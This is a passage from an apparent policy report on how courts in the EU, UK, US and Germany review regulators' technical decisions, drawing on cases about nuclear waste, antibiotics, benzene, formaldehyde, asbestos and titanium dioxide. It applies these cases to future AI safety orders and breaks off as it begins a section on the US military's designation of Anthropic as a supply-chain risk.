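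The Court of Justice disagreed, saying that judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything relevant, and that it can support the conclusion. The Court thought this especially important when a decision depends on a chain of future events. Decisions about AI models often do, since an attacker has to choose the model, get useful help from it and then carry out the attack.

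The EU courts don't always look this closely. Hamilton and Padley (2025), in *Challenging regulatory decisions*, note that the General Court deferred considerably to the Commission when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation as a "gatekeeper" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The court may show similar deference when a provider disputes its model's classification as a systemic risk.

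Courts in the United Kingdom use the loosest of these standards, **rationality review**. In *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1948), a cinema objected to a town's ban on children under 15 at Sunday shows. The Court of Appeal held that it could intervene only if the ban was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it. Judges now also look for serious flaws in the reasoning. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the High Court struck down a cut in legal aid fees partly because it relied on badly flawed statistical analysis. Claimants in Britain can therefore challenge an AI regulator's decision over errors in its calculations, but usually not over a debatable choice between two respectable testing methods.

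### What *Loper Bright* changed

For forty years, US courts deferred to agencies even on what the law meant. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if a statute was ambiguous, judges had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishermen had objected to a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for government-approved observers on their boats. The statute mentioned such payments for some other fisheries but not for theirs.

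Chief Justice Roberts wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find for themselves. If an agency's reading "is not the best, it is not permissible". Judges may still learn from the agency's view, especially when it depends on facts within the agency's expertise. They still defer on facts and policy, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires it. In her dissent, Justice Kagan asked how a judge could decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", a question from a real case about medicines. The majority answered that courts have always dealt with technical statutes, with help from the parties.

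Congress can still leave a judgment to an agency if it does so in the statute. It can tell the agency to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or it can use a flexible word such as "appropriate". One of the Court's examples is a statute that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In such cases, judges decide how much authority the statute delegates, then check only that the agency stayed within it and reasoned properly.

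*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) covers 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months. Judges accepted the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57%. Studies of the *Chevron* period found rates above 70%.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency's reading accepted |
|---|---|---|
| An older *Chevron* ruling settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 |
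| Congress had delegated the judgment | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |

Express delegation seems to help regulators a great deal, but the figures probably overstate its effect. Judges decide whether a statute delegates a judgment, and they may be more likely to find that it does when they already think the agency's reading is sensible. Agency expertise seems to have helped less than one might expect. In the last group, agencies won 8 of the 15 cases in which judges discussed how much weight to give the agency's view, about the same rate as in the rest.

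### The Supreme Court's later cases

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) shows how the Court separates law from facts. A statute required a "detailed" environmental report on a planned railway in Utah. Mulvey and Pepson (2026) explain in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* that the Court held that judges decide what "detailed" means, but the agency mostly decides which details a particular report needs. Even Mulvey, who was lead counsel for the fishermen in *Loper Bright*, accepts with Pepson that courts should defer to the agency on which details to include.

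In *Rutherford v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced limits on an express delegation. Congress had told the Sentencing Commission to describe the "extraordinary and compelling" reasons for which a judge may shorten a prison sentence. The commission's reasons included, in some cases, serving a very long sentence that would be shorter under a later law. Congress had chosen not to apply that law to people already in prison, and the Court held six to three that this part of the commission's policy was invalid. The Court said an agency's definition must stay within the "statutory goalposts, no matter how wide they might be", as quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright Surfaces in the Supreme Court's Opinion in Rutherford* (2026). The dissenters would have asked only whether the commission had acted unreasonably.

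The Court has also let judges check an official's claim that a legal condition exists. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), it held in *Trump v. Cook* (June 2026) that courts could review whether the President had "cause" to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, and it cited *Loper Bright* in support. It would be surprising if courts could not then review what "imminent" means when a Secretary of Commerce declares a risk imminent.

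It is less clear who has the last word when the parties agree on the facts and dispute only whether the statute covers them. After the D.C. Circuit upheld efficiency rules for gas appliances, the gas industry asked the Supreme Court whether judges may defer to the agency in such cases (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*). On 8 June 2026, the Court threw out the D.C. Circuit's ruling and sent the case back (Birle, 2026, *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules*). It did so because the government's lawyer had conceded an error, so the question is still open.

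In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), by contrast, the Court upheld a rule on home-assembly gun kits because the statute covered at least some of them. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Update on VanDerStok "Deference"* (2025) calls this approach impossible to reconcile with *Loper Bright* and reports that government lawyers are trying to extend it. If they succeed, a developer would have little chance of defeating a general AI rule before the regulator applied it, since the rule would probably be lawful for at least one model.

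*Loper Bright* can also help people who want more regulation. ASAE's *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities and Risks* (2026) describes a case in which a Maryland court ruled against a federal health insurance rule because the statute probably required more protection than the government offered. A citizen with standing could make the same argument against a lax AI regulator.

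All these cases assume that the agency has a statute to work with. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. A regulator that tried to ban frontier models under an old telecommunications or trade law would probably lose. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download.

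### Who decides what a "catastrophic risk" is

The wording of an AI law determines how much a US regulator may decide. If the law lets the regulator act on a "catastrophic risk" but doesn't define the term or let the regulator define it, a judge will choose the best meaning using dictionaries, the rest of the statute and perhaps the regulator's opinion. The regulator could spend two years enforcing the law against any model that might cause 20 deaths before a court rules that "catastrophic" means thousands.

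If the law instead says "catastrophic risk, as defined by the regulator", the regulator could probably set the threshold at 20, 50 or 500 deaths, as long as it gave reasons. But if the rest of the statute dealt only with deaths and physical damage, a judge following *Rutherford* would reject a definition that included the loss of a million jobs. Courts don't always defer to an agency, even when the law tells it to set the standard. Congress told the Federal Reserve to write standards for "reasonable and proportional" debit card fees, but in October 2026 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation reported that a federal appeals court had refused to defer to the Fed's cap of 21 cents.

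Congress can also define the term itself, as the FRONTIER Act does with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The parties would then argue about words such as "imminent" instead of the number. A model that could help a terrorist at any time presents an imminent risk if the word means "possible without further warning", but not if it means "likely within days". The bill's sponsors could reduce this uncertainty by defining that word too, or by telling the Secretary to define it.

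### One order under four standards

Suppose a regulator recruits 60 people without laboratory training and asks them to produce a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Nine of the 30 who use a new AI model succeed, compared with three of the 30 who have only a search engine. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The model's developer offers to sell it only to verified laboratories. The regulator ignores the offer and orders the developer to withdraw the model, on the ground that it helps novices make a pathogen.

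| Standard | The order ignores the offer | It rejects the offer with reasons but no data | It rejects the offer with good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merits appeal | Replaced by sales to laboratories only | Probably the same | Depends on which experts the tribunal believes |
| Manifest error | Annulled | Probably annulled | Upheld |
| Arbitrary-and-capricious | Sent back | Probably upheld | Upheld |
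| British rationality | Probably upheld | Upheld | Upheld |

The tribunal in the merits appeal might think that the model probably does help novices but that laboratories can be trusted with it. It could also consider a larger study that the company finished after the order.

A US judge would be unlikely to reject the regulator's study because it was small. Ignoring the company's offer is a more serious mistake, since it resembles the agency's failure to consider airbags in *State Farm*. The regulator could repair the order by adding a paragraph explaining that laboratory accounts are easy to steal. A plausible explanation would probably be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) that agencies have no general duty to conduct studies before making a prediction.

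That paragraph would be less likely to satisfy an EU court. *Tetra Laval* requires evidence that can support the conclusion, and the principle of proportionality forbids a withdrawal if a milder measure would protect the public just as well. The regulator would want figures on how often people steal such accounts, but it would not need certainty, because EU law lets authorities take precautions while the science is unsettled.

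A British judge would ask whether a rational regulator could withdraw the model on this evidence, and the answer would be yes. British officials may generally decide which matters to consider, unless one is so obviously relevant that leaving it out would be irrational. The company could argue that its written offer was such a matter, or that the order interfered disproportionately with its property rights under the Human Rights Act. The company would have a respectable case but would probably lose.

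Only a merits appeal gives the company much protection from a wrong decision that the regulator has researched and explained well. If a later study of 3,000 people showed that the model gave no help, the tribunal could use the study to overturn the order, provided it arrived in time. Under the other three standards, the order would normally stand.

### The British choice

The United Kingdom has tried both merits appeals and judicial review for its technology regulators. The Competition and Markets Authority can give large technology companies "strategic market status" and then tell them how to behave. Under a 2024 law, a company can challenge these decisions only by judicial review, but it can appeal on the merits against a fine. As Hamilton and Padley explain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal may then replace the fine with a smaller one. A company that the authority accuses of joining a cartel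 can appeal on the merits against both the finding of a breach and the fine.

The argument for judicial review is that it respects the judgment of a specialist regulator and keeps cases short. Rules for digital markets govern future conduct, and the authority may need to adjust them every few months, which would be difficult if a tribunal reheard all the evidence each time. A fine punishes a company for past conduct and can wait for a longer hearing. Such fines can also count as criminal penalties under the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a court that can fully examine the case. The House of Lords amended the bill to return fines to judicial review, but the House of Commons reversed the change.

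Communications companies once had broader rights, and from 2003 could appeal on the merits against most decisions of Ofcom, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting. The government came to think that these appeals were slow and expensive and that large companies used them to delay regulation. Telecoms companies replied that Ofcom's price controls depended on complicated models in which it was easy to make mistakes that would be costly if left uncorrected. Parliament sided with the government in 2017 and told the tribunal to apply the principles of judicial review.

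The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Companies can appeal to a tribunal, but it applies judicial review principles even to the fine. A company could therefore get a closer review of a fine for unfair competition than of an equally large one for failing to protect children.

If Britain gives an AI regulator binding powers, it may instead borrow the review rules in its foreign investment law. Ministers can block a takeover that threatens national security, and the companies have 28 days to seek judicial review, although they can appeal against fines on the merits. If the evidence is secret, the judge can hear it without the company present, while a security-cleared lawyer argues on the company's behalf. That would suit a case about whether a model can help make a pathogen, because the tests might contain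 dangerous instructions. But the company would have to challenge an evaluation that its engineers could not read, before a judge who would decide only whether the regulator's reliance on it was rational.

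## How courts have reviewed technical decisions in other fields

Over the past fifty years, judges have applied these standards to decisions about nuclear waste, antibiotics, industrial chemicals and air pollution. The name of the standard predicts the outcome less well than expected. Regulators have won cases despite uncertain evidence when they were open about the uncertainty. They have also lost cases after years of research when they skipped a procedural step and even a non-scientist could see that it was missing.

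### Nuclear waste, antibiotics and a railway

American lawyers who want a court to defer to an agency usually cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could license a power plant, it had to consider how the plant's waste would affect the environment, although nobody had built a permanent store for it. The commission told its licensing boards to assume that nothing would escape once the waste was sealed in a salt bed several hundred metres underground. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quotes a hostile reading of this "zero-release" assumption as meaning that the waste would have no effect on humanity for at least 250,000 years.

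The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, did not dispute that such a store would probably work. It objected that the rule kept the remaining doubt out of individual licensing decisions, so that doubt could never be the reason a plant was refused a licence. The D.C. Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–0. The Court noted that the commission had described how water might get in, for instance after a meteor strike, and that its staff had modelled the consequences. The commission had also deliberately overestimated the releases before sealing. The Court added that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential".

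The United States still has no permanent store for waste from power plants. Congress chose a site in Nevada in 1987, in volcanic rock instead of salt, and the government stopped work on it in 2010. In 2012, the D.C. Circuit struck down another of the commission's rules on waste because the commission had not considered what would happen if nobody ever built a permanent store. The commission then issued no final reactor licences for about two years while it studied the question. The two judgments are compatible, since the commission had examined the uncertainty in the first case and ignored a possibility in the second, although that possibility was also much easier to ignore in 1983.

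The EU courts took a similar approach in *Pfizer v Council* (2002). Farmers were feeding healthy animals small doses of an antibiotic, virginiamycin, to make them grow faster. Denmark feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people and make a related medicine useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health. A second committee had set up a working group on resistance that was due to report in mid-1999, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a scholarly note on the case. The Council of the EU, in which national ministers meet, banned the additive in December 1998 without waiting for the group's report. Nobody had yet proved a link between such additives and resistance in humans, according to Times Higher Education.

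Pfizer, the only producer in the world, argued that the Council had misjudged the risk and misused the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before scientists have fully established a danger. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999), now called the General Court, refused to suspend the ban because public health came before economic interests. The Court of First Instance (2002) then upheld the ban and rejected all of Pfizer's claims, as summarised by the United Nations' environment programme, UNEP (2002). The court held that politicians may depart from their scientific advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight. They can act before harm is proven, provided the risk is not purely hypothetical. The Council could point to findings in the committee's own report and to a new experiment in live rats.

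The EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. Danish surveys found that resistance to virginiamycin in a common gut bacterium of chickens fell by about half between 1997 and 2000. The drop supports the Council's belief that virginiamycin caused resistance in animals, though it doesn't show how many people the ban protected.

The US Supreme Court called for deference again in *Seven County* (2025), a case about the environmental report on an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The Surface Transportation Board had estimated the emissions from burning the oil, but had not studied the effects of drilling and refining it in detail. The Board argued that these effects were irrelevant because it could not forbid a railway to carry a particular cargo, according to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). The D.C. Circuit annulled the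 Board's approval. The Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back, telling judges that they "should not micromanage" the length or detail of such reports, as quoted in Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts To Provide Substantial Deference To Agencies*.

The vote was 8–0, but SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) records that three justices joined a separate opinion. Those three reached the same result without deferring to the board, so the board would probably have won under a stricter test too. The law professor Robert Glicksman, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), mocked the Court for suddenly treating sweeping deference as a "bedrock principle". Columbia Law School expects judges to keep enforcing the duty to consider indirect effects when an agency has the power to prevent them. Within weeks, however,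 several federal agencies cited the judgment in adopting procedures for shorter reports.

### Benzene, formaldehyde and asbestos

American courts examined three decisions about cancer much more critically. The first concerned benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents. Studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia, and in 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had no direct evidence that 10 parts per million caused leukaemia. Under its general policy for carcinogens, it presumed that no amount was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the rule, it asked for comments on whether companies could meet the new limit, but not on whether the old one was dangerous.

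The US Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on a reason. Four of the five justices held that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit, because a "safe" workplace need not be free of all risk. Three of them added that OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, but did not need anything approaching scientific certainty. Justice Marshall wrote in dissent that the law contained no requirement of significant risk.

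OSHA then estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. In 1987 it adopted the same limit that the Court had rejected. Two public health researchers, Nicholson and Landrigan, estimated in 1989 that exposures during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The Court was responsible for only part of the delay, since the administration that took office in 1981 was slow to regulate. The judgment also made American agencies estimate risks in numbers, which lets outsiders check the estimates.

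In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the judges examined an agency's risk calculation in detail and found fault with it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had investigated urea-formaldehyde foam wall insulation, which gave off formaldehyde gas, for six years before banning it in homes and schools in 1982. The CPSC estimated how much gas people breathed from measurements in 1,164 insulated homes, and how dangerous the gas was from an experiment in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer at a far higher dose. A computer model combined the two and put the added cancer risk from living in such a home for nine years at between 0 and 51 in a million.

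The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the ban. It noted that 827 of the 1,164 homes belonged to people who had complained about the foam. The CPSC wanted to know the risk in an average home but had never tested a random sample. Canadian figures in a footnote to the judgment suggest how much this mattered. Insulated homes whose owners had made inquiries averaged 0.054 parts per million of formaldehyde, randomly chosen insulated homes 0.040, and homes without the foam 0.034. On these figures, the foam added 0.020 parts per million in the first group and 0.006 in the random one. The Canadian study was also flawed, because it ignored how recently builders had installed the foam.

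The judges' criticism of the rat experiment was less convincing. They thought 240 animals were too few, and wrote that 20 more or fewer cancers would have altered the predicted risk "drastically". But the usual margin of error for such a result is about 15 rats in either direction, and 20 fewer cancers would have lowered the cancer rate by only about a fifth. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in applying results from rats to people. The court was right that one experiment couldn't support a precise estimate, but a bigger experiment would not have solved that problem.

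The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* quotes the government's chief advocate there saying he did not disagree with the merit of the ban. In October 1983, the CPSC still considered the foam hazardous but turned to monitoring sales and complaints (CPSC, 1983). In 2004, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans, mostly on evidence from exposed workers. The CPSC was therefore right that the gas can cause cancer, but the classification does not settle whether the small amounts in an insulated home were dangerous.

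The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work in which its experts reviewed more than a hundred studies. The law required it to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), nobody seriously doubted that asbestos was deadly, but the Fifth Circuit held that the agency had compared a total ban with doing nothing and had not properly examined anything in between, such as warning labels or restrictions on use. The court also objected that banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would save fewer people than would die from swallowing toothpicks. Those bans would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years.

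The court struck down most of the ban. For about 25 years afterwards, the EPA did not use the same power to ban another existing chemical. Congress removed the words "least burdensome" from the law in 2016. In 2024, 35 years after the first ban, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. Companies challenged that ban in the Fifth Circuit too.

That court also made the original ruling against the benzene limit, so all three cases reflect the views of one unusually sceptical court. The laws let companies choose between several appeals courts, and the companies chose a favourable one. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would prevent this for emergency orders by requiring challenges to be filed in federal courts in Washington.

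### Leaving out a factor

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the EPA had ordered power plants and factories in 23 states to reduce emissions that drifted across state borders and formed ozone. To set the limits, it looked for the point at which spending more would bring little further improvement in air quality. Commenters warned that this calculation might change if states dropped out, and other courts later suspended the basis for the plan in 12 of the states. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the companies that had sued and were still covered, because the EPA had probably not answered that warning adequately.

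Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the number of states in the plan might make no difference because, as she read the record, the EPA had based its limits on what equipment cost across each industry. She also criticised the majority for deciding such a technical matter before a lower court had studied it fully. The majority opinion, as first published, confused nitrogen oxides, the pollutants in the case, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. The error did not affect the reasoning, but it doesn't inspire confidence in hurried review of technical questions. The EPA later supplied the missing explanation, and in March 2025, under a new president, it announced that it would reconsider the whole plan.

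The EU's courts dealt with a comparable omission in a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastics and toys. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee concluded by consensus that the fine powder should be treated as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled, and the Commission classified it that way in 2020. The committee had relied heavily on one experiment in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling the powder. Such tumours are poor evidence against a particular substance if the rats inhaled more dust than their lungs could clear, because harmless dusts might then cause tumours too.

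The committee therefore had to work out how full the rats' lungs had been, and it used the density of single particles to do so. But these particles clump together, and the clumps are less dense because of the gaps inside them. If a clump is half as dense as a single particle, the same mass of powder fills twice the space, so lungs that seemed to be coping could have been overloaded.

In *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide. The court's press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), says that the omission made the committee's findings "implausible", so relying on them was a manifest error. The judges also found that the danger did not come from a property of the substance itself. France and the Commission appealed. Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide* reports that Advocate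 General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to overturn the judgment because, in her view, the General Court had simply disagreed with how the committee weighed the evidence.

The Court of Justice partly agreed with her but still upheld the annulment. According to *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, which was a scientific question. But it had been entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors, because the committee had ignored the clumping.

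This division of work is sensible but hard to maintain. A judge can't know that clumping is relevant without understanding that clumps take up more room and that full lungs make the experiment unreliable. Both facts were easy to explain, and neither side disputed them. In a real scientific dispute, the company would say the experts had ignored a factor, the experts would say it was irrelevant, and the judge would have to decide who was right. Responding to the 2022 judgment in *Out of balance*, Weimer and Morvillo argued that the EU courts had been drifting too far into science since *Pfizer*. The campaign group foodwatch objects in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* that the final judgment invites more industry lawsuits over dangerous substances.

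The classification stayed in force during the appeal, as an annulled EU regulation normally does. In December 2025, the *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) in the EU's Official Journal confirmed that the classification no longer applied, more than nine years after France had proposed it. Nobody has shown that the powder is harmless, and the committee could reach the same conclusion again after considering the clumps.

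### When science has no answer

In the American and EU cases, somebody could in principle have done the missing test or calculation, but the German Federal Constitutional Court has twice considered what judges should do when that is impossible. The first case, in 1978, concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Fast breeders produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, and Germany had little experience with them. A neighbour challenged the building permit. The administrative court hearing his case doubted whether the general words of the Atomic Energy Act could authorise such a dangerous new technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

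The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. The Act required precautions in line with "the state of science and technology", and the court thought this flexible wording protected people better than fixed rules that would soon be out of date. It held that citizens must live with the risk that remains once harm is "practically excluded", because demanding absolute safety would forbid almost every technology. When the facts are uncertain, parliament and the government must judge the risk, and judges have no legal standard for replacing that judgment with their own.

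The builders finished the reactor in the mid-1980s, but it never went into operation. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the last permits, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991 after spending about seven billion marks. The court had left the decision to political institutions, and they did make it, but only after the reactor had been built and paid for.

The second case, in 2018, was about red kites, birds of prey that collide with wind turbines. The authorities refused two companies permits for turbines because they thought the turbines would kill too many of the birds. The companies disputed this, but ecologists had no accepted method for counting the birds' flights or for deciding how many flights were too many. The lower courts accepted the authorities' assessment as one of several defensible ones, and the companies complained that this denied them effective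 judicial protection.

The Constitutional Court ruled against the complainants. It held that judges must first investigate as far as science allows. If they reach the limit of what anyone knows, they may rely on the authority's assessment as long as it is plausible. The court said they may do so because they have nothing better to go on, not out of deference to the authority's expertise or legal role, and that they must look again once science improves. It also held that when such questions affect fundamental rights, parliament must in the longer term set standards itself or at least provide for somebody else to do so.

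In 2022 the German parliament set distances between wind turbines and nests for each of the main bird species at risk. For red kites, the law presumes that a turbine within 500 metres of a nest is too dangerous, while beyond 1,200 metres the risk is normally acceptable. A company can now find out before it applies whether it is likely to get a permit, and a judge can check the result with a map, although ecologists can dispute the distances.

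This German ruling is probably the most useful precedent for AI, although it does not bind courts in other countries. It lets a regulator act before scientists agree on a test, and it makes lawmakers responsible for resolving the lack of an agreed test. An AI law could follow it by allowing orders based on any plausible evaluation for, say, three years, and then requiring the regulator to publish a standard method. The disadvantage is that an AI evaluation method, unlike a set distance from a nest, may be obsolete by the time officials agree on it.

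### How often regulators lose

Famous cases are a poor guide to the usual result because cases often become famous for being unusual. The best-known count of outcomes, *To the Chevron Station* (Schuck and Elliott 1990), covers a sample of federal appeals court decisions about agencies from several periods between 1965 and 1988. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein 2008) examines challenges to the evidence or reasoning of two agencies, the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. In 2024, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permits for energy projects, published a count of lawsuits over environmental reports. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked challenges to the first Trump administration's regulatory decisions.

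| Count | Cases | Result for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Schuck and Elliott | Appeals against many kinds of agency decision, 1984–1988 | Won 71% to 81%, depending on the period |
| Miles and Sunstein | Appeals about evidence or reasoning, 1996–2006 | Won about 64% |
| Breakthrough Institute | 387 appeals about environmental reports, 2013–2022 | Won about 80% |
| Institute for Policy Integrity | About 250 challenges, 2017–2021 | Won about 22% |

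American agencies usually win two-thirds to four-fifths of their cases. The first Trump administration did much worse, partly because it often tried to cancel or delay rules without the explanation that *State Farm* requires. The institute also counted cases in which an agency gave up after being sued, which makes the win rate look lower than in the other counts.

These rates don't measure the chance that a court would uphold a randomly chosen decision. Companies rarely sue when they are sure to lose, and agencies tend to back down when their lawyers expect defeat, so judges mainly see cases that either side could win. If the standard of review became stricter, agencies would prepare better and companies would sue more often, so the rate might hardly change. In addition, most of the appeals in Schuck and Elliott's sample concerned individual disputes, such as those over benefits or labour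 practices, rather than scientific judgments about risk.

Miles and Sunstein found that judges appointed by Republican presidents upheld conservative agency decisions more often than liberal ones, and that judges appointed by Democrats did the opposite. The gap was well over ten percentage points for both groups, and it grew when all three judges on a panel were appointed by presidents of the same party. Both groups still upheld most decisions of both kinds. The study covered only two agencies, both of which deal with subjects the parties have fought over for decades.

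Agencies that lose in court often still achieve their goals. Schuck and Elliott followed cases that courts had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers obtained major changes in about 40% of them. If agencies lose a quarter of their cases and make major changes in 40% of those, about one lawsuit in ten leads to a major change. In *Ossification Revisited* (2000), William Jordan examined rules that the D.C. Circuit had found arbitrary between 1985 and 1995. He concluded that agencies still achieved their main goals in about 80% of the cases, usually without much delay. OSHA also achieved its main goal with the benzene limit, but after a long delay, and the asbestos ban was an exception to the pattern.

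### Whether review slows regulation

Many American lawyers believe that agencies' fear of losing in court does more damage than the losses themselves. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that agencies had become slow and timid because they were trying to answer every possible objection in advance. The effect is difficult to prove because nobody keeps records of the rules that officials decided not to write.

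The best case study is *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Mashaw and Harfst. In 1972 a federal appeals court rejected part of a car safety standard because the agency had not described its crash-test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result. Mashaw and Harfst argue that after this and other defeats, the agency turned from writing safety standards to ordering recalls of defective cars. Courts supported recalls much more readily, but Mashaw and Harfst doubted that recalls saved many lives. Because incidents are easier to prove, an AI regulator that kept losing in court over its evaluations might similarly give up preventive rules and wait for something to go wrong, which would be a bad way to deal with catastrophes.

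OSHA's record also suggests that strict judicial review can slow rulemaking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard, and 19 years in one case. Experts told the auditors that strict judicial review was one reason. They also blamed changing priorities and OSHA's many other required procedures, and the auditors could not tell how much each cause contributed.

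Statistical studies have found less of a problem. Jason and Susan Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. The department kept producing many rules and finished most of them fairly quickly, even after courts had become stricter. Richard Pierce replied that year that most federal rules are minor and uncontroversial, so studying them reveals little about the few rules that cost industry a lot of money. He seems to be right, since a department can issue hundreds of rules on hunting seasons on time while an asbestos ban takes ten years.

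In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court criticized strict review. Mondaq quotes the Court as saying that such review had "slowed down or blocked many projects" and had led "litigation-averse agencies" to write ever longer reports. In response, Columbia Law School cites a study by Ruple and Race, which found that people sued over only one in 450 decisions under the environmental reporting law between 2001 and 2013. Agencies won most of those cases.

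The Court may still be right despite these figures, because an agency that writes thousands of pages to avoid a lawsuit may well avoid it. Most of the decisions counted were also small ones that nobody had a reason to challenge. Large projects can face long delays. The Breakthrough Institute found that an average of about four years passed between an environmental report and the end of the appeal. Review probably does little to slow ordinary regulation but a good deal to slow expensive rules about uncertain risks, such as restrictions on frontier models.

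### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could easily repeat some of these regulators' mistakes. Suppose officials want to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and they test it with 1,000 questions from users who had complained about it. If it fails on 300 and they report a failure rate of 30%, they have made the CPSC's mistake with the complaint homes, and a judge could see this without knowing how the chatbot works. The same 300 failures would be good evidence for a more modest claim, such as that the filters do not work reliably. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the complaints pointed to "a real problem", but objected to the exact risk estimate that the CPSC had based on those homes.

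An AI regulator could also easily avoid the omissions in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* and *Ohio v. EPA*. Being open about uncertainty helped the nuclear commission in *Baltimore Gas*, but it would help less under a law that requires officials to find a significant or imminent risk before they act.

Other patterns depend on decades of agreement about how to test things. Toxicologists who disagree about benzene still largely agree on how many animals to use in an experiment, how long to expose them, which to leave unexposed and what counts as a tumour. In the titanium dioxide case, both sides accepted that overloaded lungs would make the experiment unreliable, so the judges could concentrate on one number. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on how hard to try to get a dangerous answer out of a model, or on how to convert a test score into a number of likely deaths, so a judge can't easily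 tell a bad evaluation from an unusual one.

This could help either side. A judge could follow *Baltimore Gas* and defer to the regulator because it is working at the frontiers of science, or follow the benzene case and find that it assumed a danger instead of showing one. The wording of the law would matter a great deal, because the benzene ruling depended on a requirement that four justices found in the statute, whereas the nuclear commission in *Baltimore Gas* only had to consider environmental effects and explain its decision.

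The reassuring figures about what happens after a regulator loses in court probably don't apply to AI. OSHA could adopt its 1978 benzene limit again in 1987 because benzene was just as poisonous and workers were still breathing it. A regulator that needed even 18 months to repeat its evaluation of an AI model might have to start again with the model's successor. In that case the developer would have won in practice, even if every official and judge eventually agreed that the first order was justified.

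## How courts have reviewed decisions about AI companies

The most detailed judgments so far about what an AI model can do, and how far its developer controls it, come from a company's dispute with the military, not with a safety regulator. In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and excluded its Claude models. This was a procurement and national security decision made during a war, and American judges defer to officials more on such decisions than they would to a body that tests AI products for the public. But the case raised questions that would also arise in a safety regulator's case, such as whether a developer can change a model after delivering it. Two courts reviewed the designation and reached opposite results within a month.

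### How the dispute began

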